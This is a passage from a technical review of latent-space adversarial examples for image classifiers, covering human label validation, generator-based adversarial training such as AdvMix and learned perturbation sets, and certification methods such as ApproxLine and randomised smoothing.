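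Raters also need to know the classes. Riccio and Tonella recruited their raters on Mechanical Turk, although they define a valid input as one that human domain experts can recognise. That is reasonable for digits and pizzas, but a crowdworker who answers "none of these" for a dog may not know the breed. Dunn and colleagues let their judges search the web for examples for this reason. Fazlija and colleagues also screened for colour vision, excluding anyone who misread one of five colour-blindness test images, because a colour-blind participant would overlook many colour edits.

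Finally, the raters should see a random sample of the attack's successes, because hand-picked examples can't show how often the attack preserves the label. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) examined a similar problem, the effect of selection on realism. In its main phase, participants saw 149 real photographs and the 450 most photorealistic images the team could generate. In a second phase, the team stopped selecting images, so that the difference in participants' accuracy would show the effect of selection. For an attack, multiplying the label preservation rate in a random sample of successes by the attack's success rate gives an estimate of the share of attempts that produce a real error. An attack that fools the classifier 95% of the time and preserves the label in 60% of those cases finds a real error in 57% of attempts.

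### Sinvad and four other generators

Riccio and Tonella audited five programs that software engineers use to find images a classifier gets wrong. The same programs later supplied DeepNaqqal's images. Only two of them, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations (by Dunn and colleagues), use generative models. Sinvad adds a random number to one entry of a latent code and uses the classifier's output to guide the search. Another of the five, DeepJanus, is Riccio and Tonella's own program, so their audit was not fully independent.

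Each program produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. Each also produced 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which doesn't work on that dataset. All the digits were supposed to be 5s, and all the ImageNet pictures were supposed to be pizzas. The team recruited 220 workers and had two of them label each image. Every survey included one trivially easy picture, and the team rejected the answers of anyone who got it wrong. The team also discarded any image for which one worker named a class and the other said it showed none.

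The table's last column shows the share of all the images the program produced that were both valid and kept their original label. It is calculated from the published percentages.

| Task and generator | Raters agreed on validity | Valid, of those | Label preserved, of the valid | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 93% | 81% | 92% | 69 of 100 |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 99% | 100% | 99% | 98 of 100 |
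| MNIST, Sinvad | 96% | 100% | 58% | 56 of 100 |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 94% | 99% | 54% | 50 of 100 |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 96% | 100% | 93% | 89 of 100 |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 68% | 77% | 79% | 41 of 100 |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 73% | 96% | 50% | 35 of 100 |
| SVHN, Sinvad | 74% | 90% | 9% | 6 of 100 |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 75% | 81% | 46% | 28 of 100 |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 76% | 61% | 9% | 4 of 100 |
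| ImageNet, DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% | 17 of 20 |
| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% | 19 of 20 |
| ImageNet, Sinvad | 50% | 60% | 83% | 5 of 20 |
| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 of 20 |

On MNIST, almost all the images from the two programs that use generative models were readable digits, but nearly half of those digits were no longer 5s. DLFuzz's light pixel noise left 99% of the labels unchanged, so the workers could evidently recognise a 5, and the label changes for the other two programs came from latent searches that had altered the digits.

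The SVHN results are harder to interpret. DLFuzz again made only slight changes, yet only half of its valid images kept their label. Light noise is unlikely to turn one digit into another that often. SVHN photographs are very small and sometimes include parts of neighbouring house numbers, so workers may have misread many of them even without an attack, but Riccio and Tonella report no labels for unaltered images. If DLFuzz's 50% is a rough baseline, the 46% for Feature Perturbations is not unusually low, but Sinvad's 9% is far too low for poor photographs to explain.

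Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad does badly because it lets the generator's internal values leave the range seen in training, whereas Feature Perturbations keeps them inside it. This could explain the ImageNet results, where workers judged several of Sinvad's images to be jumbles with no real object in them. But leaving the range can't be the whole explanation, since Feature Perturbations also changed nearly half of the MNIST labels. Turning a 5 into a 6 is an easy way to change an accurate classifier's answer, and keeping the values within the usual range doesn't prevent it.

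The perfect score for Feature Perturbations on ImageNet is based on 20 pictures of one easily recognised food. Even if the true rate were 86%, a score of 20 out of 20 would occur about one time in twenty. Dunn and colleagues' own judges saw pictures from many classes and rejected many of them even before any edit.

The paper reports that DAIV and SelfOracle, the two automatic validators based on VAEs, accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the workers about validity 78% of the time, averaged over the three datasets. The workers accepted a similar share, about 88% by the same kind of average, but their verdicts on individual images often differed from the validators'. The validators wrongly rejected many of DeepXplore's MNIST digits, whose backgrounds, unlike those in the training data, were often not completely black. They accepted every ImageNet picture, including those in which neither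 worker saw an object. Both also accepted all 100 of Sinvad's SVHN images, of which 6 were confirmed errors.

### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models under one search

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations differ in their search methods as well as their generators. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, a later study on which Riccio also worked, applied one search method to a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion. The five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. The search is a genetic algorithm:

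1. Take 100 starting codes and discard any whose picture the classifier already gets wrong.
2. For each remaining code, make 25 variants by adding random noise, whose strength depends on a step size $\delta$.
3. Keep the ten variants for which the classifier's confidence in the original class exceeds its confidence in any other class by the least. Replace the rest by combining pairs of the ten and adding more noise.
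4. If the best score hasn't changed, double $\delta$; otherwise set it back to its starting value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the classifier errs or 250 rounds have passed.

The small starting step was a ten-thousandth of the range of the generator's latent values, and the large one was a thousandth. Two workers labelled each misclassified picture, and 364 workers took part. The denominator of the team's validity percentage included pictures on which the workers disagreed, whereas Riccio and Tonella excluded such pictures. The percentages in the two studies are therefore not comparable, so the table gives counts.

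| Task | Generator | Small step: misclassified | Valid | Label preserved | Large step: misclassified | Valid | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 4 | 2 | 2 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 8 | 6 | 5 | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 44 | 20 | 6 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | VAE | 33 | 17 | 7 | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| SVHN | GAN | 36 | 11 | 5 | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 66 | 26 | 15 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
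| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 32 | 17 | 5 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 46 | 21 | 4 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 78 | 47 | 29 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 63 | 23 | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 86 | 79 | 39 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Pizza | GAN | 87 | 77 | 36 | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 71 | 70 | 65 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

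Across the whole table, the searches found 1,819 apparent errors, of which people confirmed 634, or 35%. The rest include pictures on which the two workers disagreed, so not all of them had changed labels. Still, relying on the classifier's answer alone would have produced an error count nearly three times the number people confirmed.

Stable Diffusion did best on pictures of objects. On CIFAR-10 with the large step, it produced 37 confirmed errors and the GAN produced 5. The paper describes this lead as up to 32 times, but 32 is the difference between the counts, and the ratio is about seven. Stable Diffusion did poorly on digits, and the team suspects that a model trained on colour pictures adapts badly to greyscale. The VAE's shares on ImageNet look good because the search used only the starting images that the classifier recognised, which were 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears and 25 of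 its pizzas.

For the GAN and Stable Diffusion, the "original label" is only the conditioning label, the class the generator was asked to produce. Both started from random codes, whereas the VAE's starting codes came from labelled test photographs. The classifier's prediction was the only check that their starting pictures showed the requested class, so some pictures whose label seems to have changed may never have shown that class.

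Stable Diffusion's guidance scale controls how closely a picture follows the text prompt, with lower values loosening the connection, according to the paper. The team used 3.5 for the starting pictures but 1.4 while searching for mistakes. This weakened the instruction to draw the right class during the search, which may account for some of the lost labels.

The team found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation. In total, people confirmed 38% of the apparent errors with the small step and 33% with the large one. This is a weak test because the search doubles its step whenever it gets stuck. On MNIST, GAN searches with the small step ran for 242 rounds on average, so their later steps could have been much larger than the first.

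Both audits used BigGAN to generate images of pizzas, so their results can be compared. People confirmed 5 of 20 images from Sinvad, all 20 from Feature Perturbations, and 36 of 87 or 44 of 99 from the genetic search, depending on the step. The target classifiers and answer lists differed, but the spread is wide enough to suggest that the search method matters a great deal even with the same generator.

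Among the studies described here, the benchmark is also the broadest source of human labels for searches through a diffusion model's latent codes. Most human studies of newer diffusion attacks asked about something other than the label. Shaar and colleagues asked participants whether pictures were modified, and Fazlija and colleagues asked raters to judge realism. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* comes closer with its "same item" question, which suits a label such as an object's identity better than a choice among classes.

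### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues wanted a rule that would leave little room to argue about the label. At least three people, called taskers, would judge each picture submitted to their contest, answering whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. A tasker could answer "definitely yes" only if they were also confident that no other tasker would guess "no". The picture would be rejected unless all the taskers answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other.

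The rule also required the object to fill at least half of the picture, lie entirely inside the frame and have nothing in front of it. Toys, paintings and sculptures didn't count, but photorealistic computer renderings did, so a good enough generator could have produced a valid entry. Defenders who found an accepted picture ambiguous could appeal to a review board.

A model could decline to answer, as long as it answered correctly on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. One confident error on an accepted picture would defeat it. The first model to go undefeated for 90 days would win half the prize money.

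Such a strict rule suits a contest because an attacker needs only one accepted picture and can tolerate many rejections. It is less suitable for measuring how often an attack works, since it would reject many pictures that most people would label without hesitation. It also excludes a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car, though a real cyclist detector should recognise it.

Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited entries for a warm-up round that tested models against three fixed attacks instead of human opponents. The attacks were two kinds of small pixel change and a set of rotations and shifts, so the organisers could keep the original labels. The main contest would begin once someone had conclusively solved the warm-up. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% against all three attacks at 80%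 coverage, which lets a model leave out a fifth of the pictures. In April 2020, an announcement on Brown and colleagues' project page said the organisers were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

The main contest apparently never opened. The project's code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to its Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, and a December 2025 record of Brown and colleagues' code still lists that date. Taskers had used the unanimity rule to build the dataset, but there is no sign that they ever applied it to pictures from attackers who could submit anything.

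### When raters disagree

Requiring a unanimous panel can give a very different result from taking a majority vote on the same picture. Suppose some share of all people would label a picture a 5, and the raters are drawn at random from that population. The table shows the chance that a panel accepts the picture as a 5.

| People who would say "5" | Both of two raters | All of three raters | Majority of five | All of five raters |
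|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 30% | 17% | 59% | 5% |
| 70% | 49% | 34% | 84% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 99% | 59% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A majority vote among five raters will usually accept an image even if three people in ten would not read it as the intended digit. Requiring all five to agree will reject about two in five of the images that 90% of people read as intended. Adding raters makes a majority vote more accurate but a unanimity rule stricter, so "all raters agreed" means little unless the panel size is also reported.

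Discarding pictures on which raters disagree can inflate the validity rate. If 70% of people would call each picture valid, two independent raters would both say "valid" 49% of the time, both say "invalid" 9% of the time, and disagree 42% of the time. A researcher who drops the disagreements would report that 49 out of 58 pictures, or 84%, are valid. In Riccio and Tonella's audit, Sinvad's 60% validity on ImageNet is based on the ten pictures on which raters agreed. Depending on how one counts the other ten, the figure could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

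Latent searches may produce more of these disputed pictures than other attacks. A typical search stops soon after the classifier's answer changes, and an accurate classifier changes its answer near the point where people change theirs. On ImageNet, the two workers disagreed on half of Sinvad's pictures and none from the other three programs. The workers in the DeepNaqqal study seem to have followed the same pattern, and Reznik and colleagues' participants also disagreed fairly often about pictures that mixed two classes. On SVHN, however, workers disagreed on 24% to 32% of the pictures from every program, which again suggests that the quality of the photographs was the cause.

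Raters may disagree because someone was careless, because they understand a class differently, or because the image supports more than one answer. Attention checks and extra raters reduce the effect of carelessness, and better instructions help with unclear classes. If the image supports two answers, more raters will only measure the split more precisely. The definition of an adversarial example requires the oracle $o(x)$ to have a single correct value, and for such an image it has none.

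When people disagree about an image, Fazlija and colleagues' definition uses the most common human label. If 51% of people see a 5 and 49% see a 6, the label is 5, and a classifier that outputs "6" has made an error. That seems too harsh when almost half the people agree with the classifier. Counting the votes for the classifier's label as well as the original label would help. Suppose six out of ten people see a 5. If the other four see a 6, "6" is a defensible label, but if they see no digit, nobody supports it. A majority vote gives the same result in both cases, so researchers can distinguish them only by keeping the individual answers, which Brown and colleagues had planned to publish alongside every submitted picture.

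## Training and certifying classifiers against generated changes

Developers can also use latent searches defensively. They can train a classifier on the images that a search finds, or try to prove that no image in some set fools it. Both methods require them to first specify which changed images should keep their label. The work described here specifies these images with a generator instead of the norm ball used for pixel attacks.

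### Replacing the norm ball

Adversarial training against pixel noise solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the loss $J$ on a training image $x$. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, which adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on whatever the attack found. A generator $g$ changes only the inner part:

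$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta} J\big(f_\theta(g(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $z$ is the latent code of $x$, and $\zeta$ is a change to that code of size at most $\eta$. The images $g(z+\zeta)$ form the equivalence set of $x$, so the objective gives them all the label $y$.

If the search turns a 5 into a clear 6, the classifier learns to call that 6 a 5. A search against an accurate classifier tends to find such images whenever the equivalence set contains them. The choice of set therefore matters even more in training than in an attack.

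### A separate generator for each class

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, describe realistic images as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image $\tilde x$ on this surface that the classifier gets wrong although the original label is still the most probable one:

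$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for all } y'\neq y .$$

Nobody knows the true probabilities $p$, so Stutz and colleagues train a separate generator for each class, using a VAE-GAN, which combines a VAE with a GAN's discriminator. A decoder trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, so the search should be able to move each of the ten latent variables by up to 0.3 without leaving the class. This precaution is sensible but not a guarantee. They acknowledge that their generators are approximate and that some of the results, such as an irregular letter A, are not strictly on the true manifold.

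They also built a dataset, FONTS, whose generator they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Ordinary pixel attacks on these letters left the manifold, and the closest undamaged letter to an attacked one was almost always the original. On-manifold attacks succeeded less often as the classifier trained on more images, and their success rate fell along with its error on ordinary test images. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, since an on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong.

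Training on these examples should therefore improve ordinary accuracy, and it did, but the gain depended on the generator. The gain was large on FONTS, especially with few training images. It was smaller on the handwritten characters of EMNIST and smaller still on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that the VAE-GANs approximated less well. On both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the team recovered the gain by replacing the generator with a search over six numbers that shift, shear, scale and rotate the picture. These simple changes are known to preserve the label, and they were more useful than a poor generator.

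### Mixing StyleGAN codes

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, use one generator for all classes and restrict which variables the search may change. They split the code into a part $z_\parallel$ that may carry the label and a part $z_\perp$ that they assume doesn't:

$$P(y\mid z_\parallel,z_\perp)=P(y\mid z_\parallel).$$

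The inner maximisation then runs over $z_\perp$ alone, and the new value can be far from the original one. For faces, $z_\perp$ consists of StyleGAN's fine styles, from the 128×128 layers upwards. The method, called AdvMix, works as follows:

1. Invert every training photograph into StyleGAN's styles. This has to be done only once.
2. Replace the photograph's fine styles with those of a randomly generated face.
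3. Adjust the new styles to raise the classifier's loss, but keep each value within 0.03 of where it started.
4. Try up to five random faces, and stop early if the classifier makes a mistake.
5. Train on the resulting picture with the photograph's original label.

Because step 3 allows only small movements, most of the exploration comes from the random draws. A simpler version, RandMix, makes one random draw and skips the search. Gowal and colleagues compared the two methods with ordinary training and with adversarial training on pixel noise. The table gives accuracy on unaltered CelebA test photographs.

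| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| Pixel noise, 4/255 | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% |
| Pixel noise, 8/255 | 95.22% | 89.29% | 79.46% | 74.39% |
| RandMix | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
| AdvMix | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

AdvMix was the most accurate on all four attributes and cut the error rate for smiling by about a fifth. Pixel training at 4/255 raised accuracy on smiling by almost a percentage point, although the paper claims that pixel training consistently lowers accuracy on clean photographs.

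The assumption about $z_\perp$ is plausible for smiling, since StyleGAN's earlier layers shape the mouth. Shrinking the faces to 64 by 64 pixels for the classifier also removes most of the fine detail and leaves mainly changes of colour. The assumption would be false for an attribute such as hair colour. Gowal and colleagues withhold the names of the other three attributes because of their "sensitive connotation", so readers can't check whether the assumption holds for them. But accuracy on real photographs rose for all three, which would be surprising if the mixing had often changed the attribute.

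### Learning the changes from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, collect pairs $(x,\tilde x)$ in which the second image is a changed version of the first, such as the same room under a different lamp. They then train a generator to imitate these changes. Because they know when collecting the pairs that the change does not affect the label, they don't have to guess which latent variables are harmless.

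The generator is a conditional VAE with three networks. The encoder sees both images and returns a distribution $q$ over codes that describe the change. The prior network sees only $x$ and predicts which codes are likely, with mean $\mu(x)$ and spread $\sigma(x)$. The decoder $g(z,x)$ applies the change described by $z$ to the image $x$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid\tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\big]-KL\big(q(z\mid\tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

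The left-hand term rewards the decoder for reproducing $\tilde x$. The right-hand term penalises the encoder for using codes that the prior network considers unlikely. The learned equivalence set is then

$$S(x)=\{g(z,x)\ :\ z=\mu(x)+u\cdot\sigma(x),\ \|u\|_2\le\epsilon\}.$$

Wong and Kolter require two properties of such a set. The *necessary subset* property says that for a real pair, $S(x)$ must contain an image within a small distance $\delta$ of $\tilde x$, so that the set doesn't miss real changes. The *sufficient likelihood* property says that random codes from the set must give $\tilde x$ a high enough average likelihood, which makes random samples useful as extra training data. The paper proves that a well-trained conditional VAE has both. For example, suppose that the reproduction term in the training objective is at least $R$, that an image has $m$ colour values, and that a radius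 $r$ contains a share $1-\alpha$ of the prior distribution. Then some code in a ball slightly larger than $r$ reproduces $\tilde x$ with a squared error of at most

$$-\frac{2R+m\log(2\pi)}{1-\alpha}.$$

This reaches zero if $R$ reaches its theoretical maximum, though Wong and Kolter note that real VAEs may not get there.

Neither property stops the set from containing too much. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that has a single spike of height $a$ and width $2/a^2$. As $a$ grows, the function's average tends to zero while its maximum tends to infinity. A decoder can likewise be accurate for nearly all codes and badly wrong for a few, and an adversarial search looks for those few. Wong and Kolter set $\epsilon$ to the smallest radius that covers the encoder's average code for every pair in a validation set. They argue that it is better for the set to be too large than too small,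 because a small set would leave out real attacks. However, a large set can include more images whose true label has changed.

### Results on corruptions and lighting

One experiment used CIFAR-10 images with 12 computer-made corruptions, including blur, fog, snow and heavy JPEG compression. The next table gives accuracy on clean test images, on these corruptions and on three others that no training method had used. The last two columns show accuracy after a search through the conditional VAE's codes. A radius of 3.9 covers half the codes of real corruptions, and 10.2 covers three quarters.

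| Training | Clean | Same corruptions | New corruptions | Search, $\epsilon=3.9$ | Search, $\epsilon=10.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random VAE samples | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst-case VAE images | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| $\ell_2$ pixel noise | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
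| $\ell_\infty$ pixel noise | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

Training with the VAE beat training on the corrupted images by about three to five points on the three ordinary measures. The benefit carried over to the new corruptions, so the classifier had learned more than the VAE's peculiarities. Random samples gave almost all of this benefit, and searching for the worst case helped mainly when the test was another search through the same VAE.

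The other experiment used real lighting changes. Its dataset has about 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and the network has to name the material at every pixel. A network trained under one fixed light was right on 37.2% of the pixels in test photographs with varied lighting. Training on the real variations raised this to 45.2%. Training on images from a VAE that had learned from those photographs raised it less, to 41.5% with random samples and 41.7% with worst-case images.

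Worst-case training was again the most accurate when the VAE also generated the test images. At the full radius, its accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for training on the real variations. At this radius, though, the search had begun to produce images with dark shadows that hid objects. A person seeing only the darkened image might not be able to name the material either, so some of the remaining errors may not be due to the network.

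### Pixel noise and other generators

Robustness to on-manifold attacks gave little protection against pixel noise. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of pixel attacks hardly depended on a network's test error, except among networks trained on such attacks. Training on both pixel attacks and on-manifold examples improved accuracy but reduced robustness to pixel noise. Poursaeed and colleagues improved accuracy on a mix of attacks not used in training, including pixel noise, but they also trained on changes to StyleGAN's noise inputs, which are closer to pixel noise.

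Training on pixel noise gave partial protection against VAE-generated changes. The two networks trained this way scored 20.6% and 23.6% against the wider VAE search, about twice the 10.1% of ordinary training but far below the 55.6% of training on that VAE. Wong and Kolter downloaded these two networks already trained, so other differences in training may also have contributed.

None of these studies trains a classifier against one generator and then uses another to search for its errors. In the closest test, Gowal and colleagues deliberately biased their generator. They coloured MNIST digits red, green or blue, trained StyleGAN mostly on red ones, and used it to train a linear classifier.

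| StyleGAN's training data | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

When 99.9% of the digits were red, random draws almost never produced green or blue ones, and RandMix's accuracy collapsed. AdvMix searched for the colours the classifier got wrong, so their rarity made no difference. When the generator was unbiased, AdvMix was about 3.5 points less accurate than RandMix, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial training. The result suggests that worst-case training doesn't depend much on how often a generator produces a variation, as long as the generator can produce it. A StyleGAN trained without blue digits might not be able to generate them.

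### Certifying a path through latent space

A search that finds no errors may simply have missed them. A certificate rules this out for every code in a set, even though there are infinitely many. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, prove such results for straight paths between two codes $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$\{e_1+\alpha(e_2-e_1)\ :\ 0\le\alpha\le1\}.$$

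If $e_1$ encodes a photograph of a face and $e_2$ encodes its mirror image, decoding the points between $e_1$ and $e_2$ produces images of the head turning. The aim is to prove that a network that detects 40 facial attributes gives the same predictions for all of these images.

The verifier ApproxLine sends the whole segment through the decoder and then through the detector, layer by layer. A linear operation turns one straight segment into another. Between these operations, the network replaces negative values with zero, which bends the segment wherever a value changes sign. After many layers, the segment becomes a chain of a huge number of short pieces, and tracking every piece exactly often runs out of memory. ApproxLine therefore replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with a box, which stores only the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. The box contains all the points on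 those pieces as well as others, so anything proved for the box also holds for the pieces.

Most earlier verifiers enclose all possible images in a single convex shape. A convex shape that contains a face turned left and a face turned right must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless double image. The convex methods in Mirman and colleagues' comparison couldn't prove anything useful about these paths.

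ApproxLine can give a deterministic guarantee that the classifier's answer for an attribute never changes along the path, or probabilistic bounds on the share of the path where it stays the same. To compute the bounds, it weights each piece or box by its share of the original segment's length. The lower bound is the sum of the shares where the answer certainly stays the same, and the upper bound also includes those where it might. Random sampling can estimate the same quantity, but its interval has a small chance of missing the true value.

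The experiments used faces of 64 by 64 pixels, and the decoder and detector had about 99,000 neurons combined. Across 100 pairs of photographs, the average upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002, and each pair took less than 30 seconds on average. Mirman and colleagues proved that at least 32 of the detector's 40 answers never changed as one head turned, and proved the same for 30 answers as one face gained a moustache. The "no beard" answer stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path.

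These guarantees cover only the images that the decoder generates from one line of codes for one face. They don't cover other moustaches, codes slightly to the side of the line, or even the original photograph unless the decoder reproduces it perfectly. Like certificates for pixel noise, they concern whether the answer changes, not whether it is right. The moustache direction comes from subtracting average codes, so it may also add a beard, in which case the detector's answer for the "no beard" attribute should change. Mirman and colleagues accept that someone must trust either the generator or the detector, since otherwise the proof shows only that the two are consistent. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work, calls the verifier GenProve and offers the same two kinds of guarantee.

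*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents GCERT, a framework that represents each kind of edit as a direction in latent space and requires the directions to be independent, so that one edit doesn't cause another. The paper proves that a certificate obtained through a generator is sound only if the verifier is sound and the latent segment includes the codes of all the changed images it is supposed to cover. The verifier's soundness is a mathematical question, but whether the segment includes all those codes depends on how well the generator learned the change.

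### Certifying a ball of codes

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses conditional VAEs to define sets larger than a single line. Its verifier starts with a rough approximation of the networks and refines it where the proof fails. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark of this type, which joins a generator that shears digits to an MNIST classifier. The verifier must prove that every image generated from a ball of latent codes gets the correct label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that the classifiers this approach can handle are still smaller than common networks such as ResNet. Both this work and the 2022 paper recommend that people check the generated changes and any counterexamples, because a generator may not match the real change.

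Wong and Kolter's certificates work with larger networks because they use randomised smoothing, which needs only the classifier's answers. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the latent code many times, generates an image each time and takes a majority vote. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p>0.5$, then moving the centre of the noise by less than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

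can't change the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The probability comes from 10,000 samples, so each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

With the largest noise level, they certified 39.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 3.9 and none at 10.2. The smaller radius covers most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression but not fog or snow, whose codes lie farther out. The noise also reduced accuracy on the three new corruptions to 65.0%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

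In latent space, this technique's guarantee also may not cover the deployed classifier. In pixel space, adding noise $w$ to an attacked image $x+\delta$ is the same as shifting the centre of the noise around the original image $x$ by $\delta$, because $(x+\delta)+w=x+(\delta+w)$. In latent space, the theorem covers votes over $g(u+w,x)$, where $u$ is the attacker's change and $w$ is now latent noise. A deployed classifier receives only the changed image $\tilde x=g(u,x)$, so its votes would come from $g(w,\tilde x)$. These votes can differ from those the theorem covers unless the generator's changes add like pixel noise, so that $g(w,g(u,x))=g(u+w,x)$.

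### Diffusion models in recent defences

Several defences from 2025 and 2026 used diffusion models, but mostly against pixel noise. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, the defender adds Gaussian noise to the picture itself, removes it with a diffusion model, and takes a vote over a classifier's predictions on many cleaned copies. The certificate covers an $\ell_2$ ball of pixel changes and does not cover changes in pose or lighting. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes these methods as the strongest of their kind and replaces the separate denoiser and classifier with a single network. Diffusion-denoised smoothing is also slow, and *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) measured about 25.6 minutes per image for one such method. Its own method was 9 to 12 times faster than the leading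 diffusion methods, and only diffusion-based methods certified more images in its main comparison.

The search in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) comes closer to the latent objective. The denoiser doesn't restore a picture exactly, so the classifier receives a slightly different image. The paper adds noise to a clean picture, denoises it in one step, and uses gradient ascent to find noise that makes the classifier err on the result. The picture is meant to look unchanged, although large search steps distort it badly. This is a worst-case search over the images a diffusion model can produce, but the certificate it supports is against pixel noise.

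Other defences clean the picture with a diffusion model but give no proof of robustness, and their measured robustness has been unreliable. The cleaning is random, so attackers struggle to compute useful gradients, and a weak attack can make the defence look strong. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that measured robustness fell to 16.8% once an evaluation controlled the randomness.

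*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model only during training. The diffusion model supplies extra images, and the classifier learns to match some of the diffusion model's internal representations. Both additions improved adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The main test was AutoAttack, a standard set of norm-bounded attacks, so the gains don't show whether the classifier also resists generated changes.

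Training against the worst latent code would take much more computation with a full diffusion sampler than with a small VAE. Wong and Kolter used a small VAE with a seven-step inner search for each training image, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 28 hours on one graphics card. With a 20-step diffusion sampler, the same search would run the denoising network 140 times per image in every pass through the data and compute gradients through all of those runs.

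## When the generative model defines which images are equivalent

The defences above give every image in a generator's equivalence set the original label, and many attacks do the same when they count successes. In both cases, a generative model decides what the right answer is. The usual case against the classifier then runs as follows:

1. The attacker asked the generator for class $y$ and received the image $g(z,y)$.
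2. A generator asked for class $y$ draws class $y$.
3. The image therefore shows $y$.
4. The target classifier gave the image another label, so the classifier is wrong.

Step 2 is the weak step. The generator learned from examples, as the classifier did, and the attack is meant to show that networks trained this way make mistakes. If the two imply different labels for an image, at least one of them is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which.

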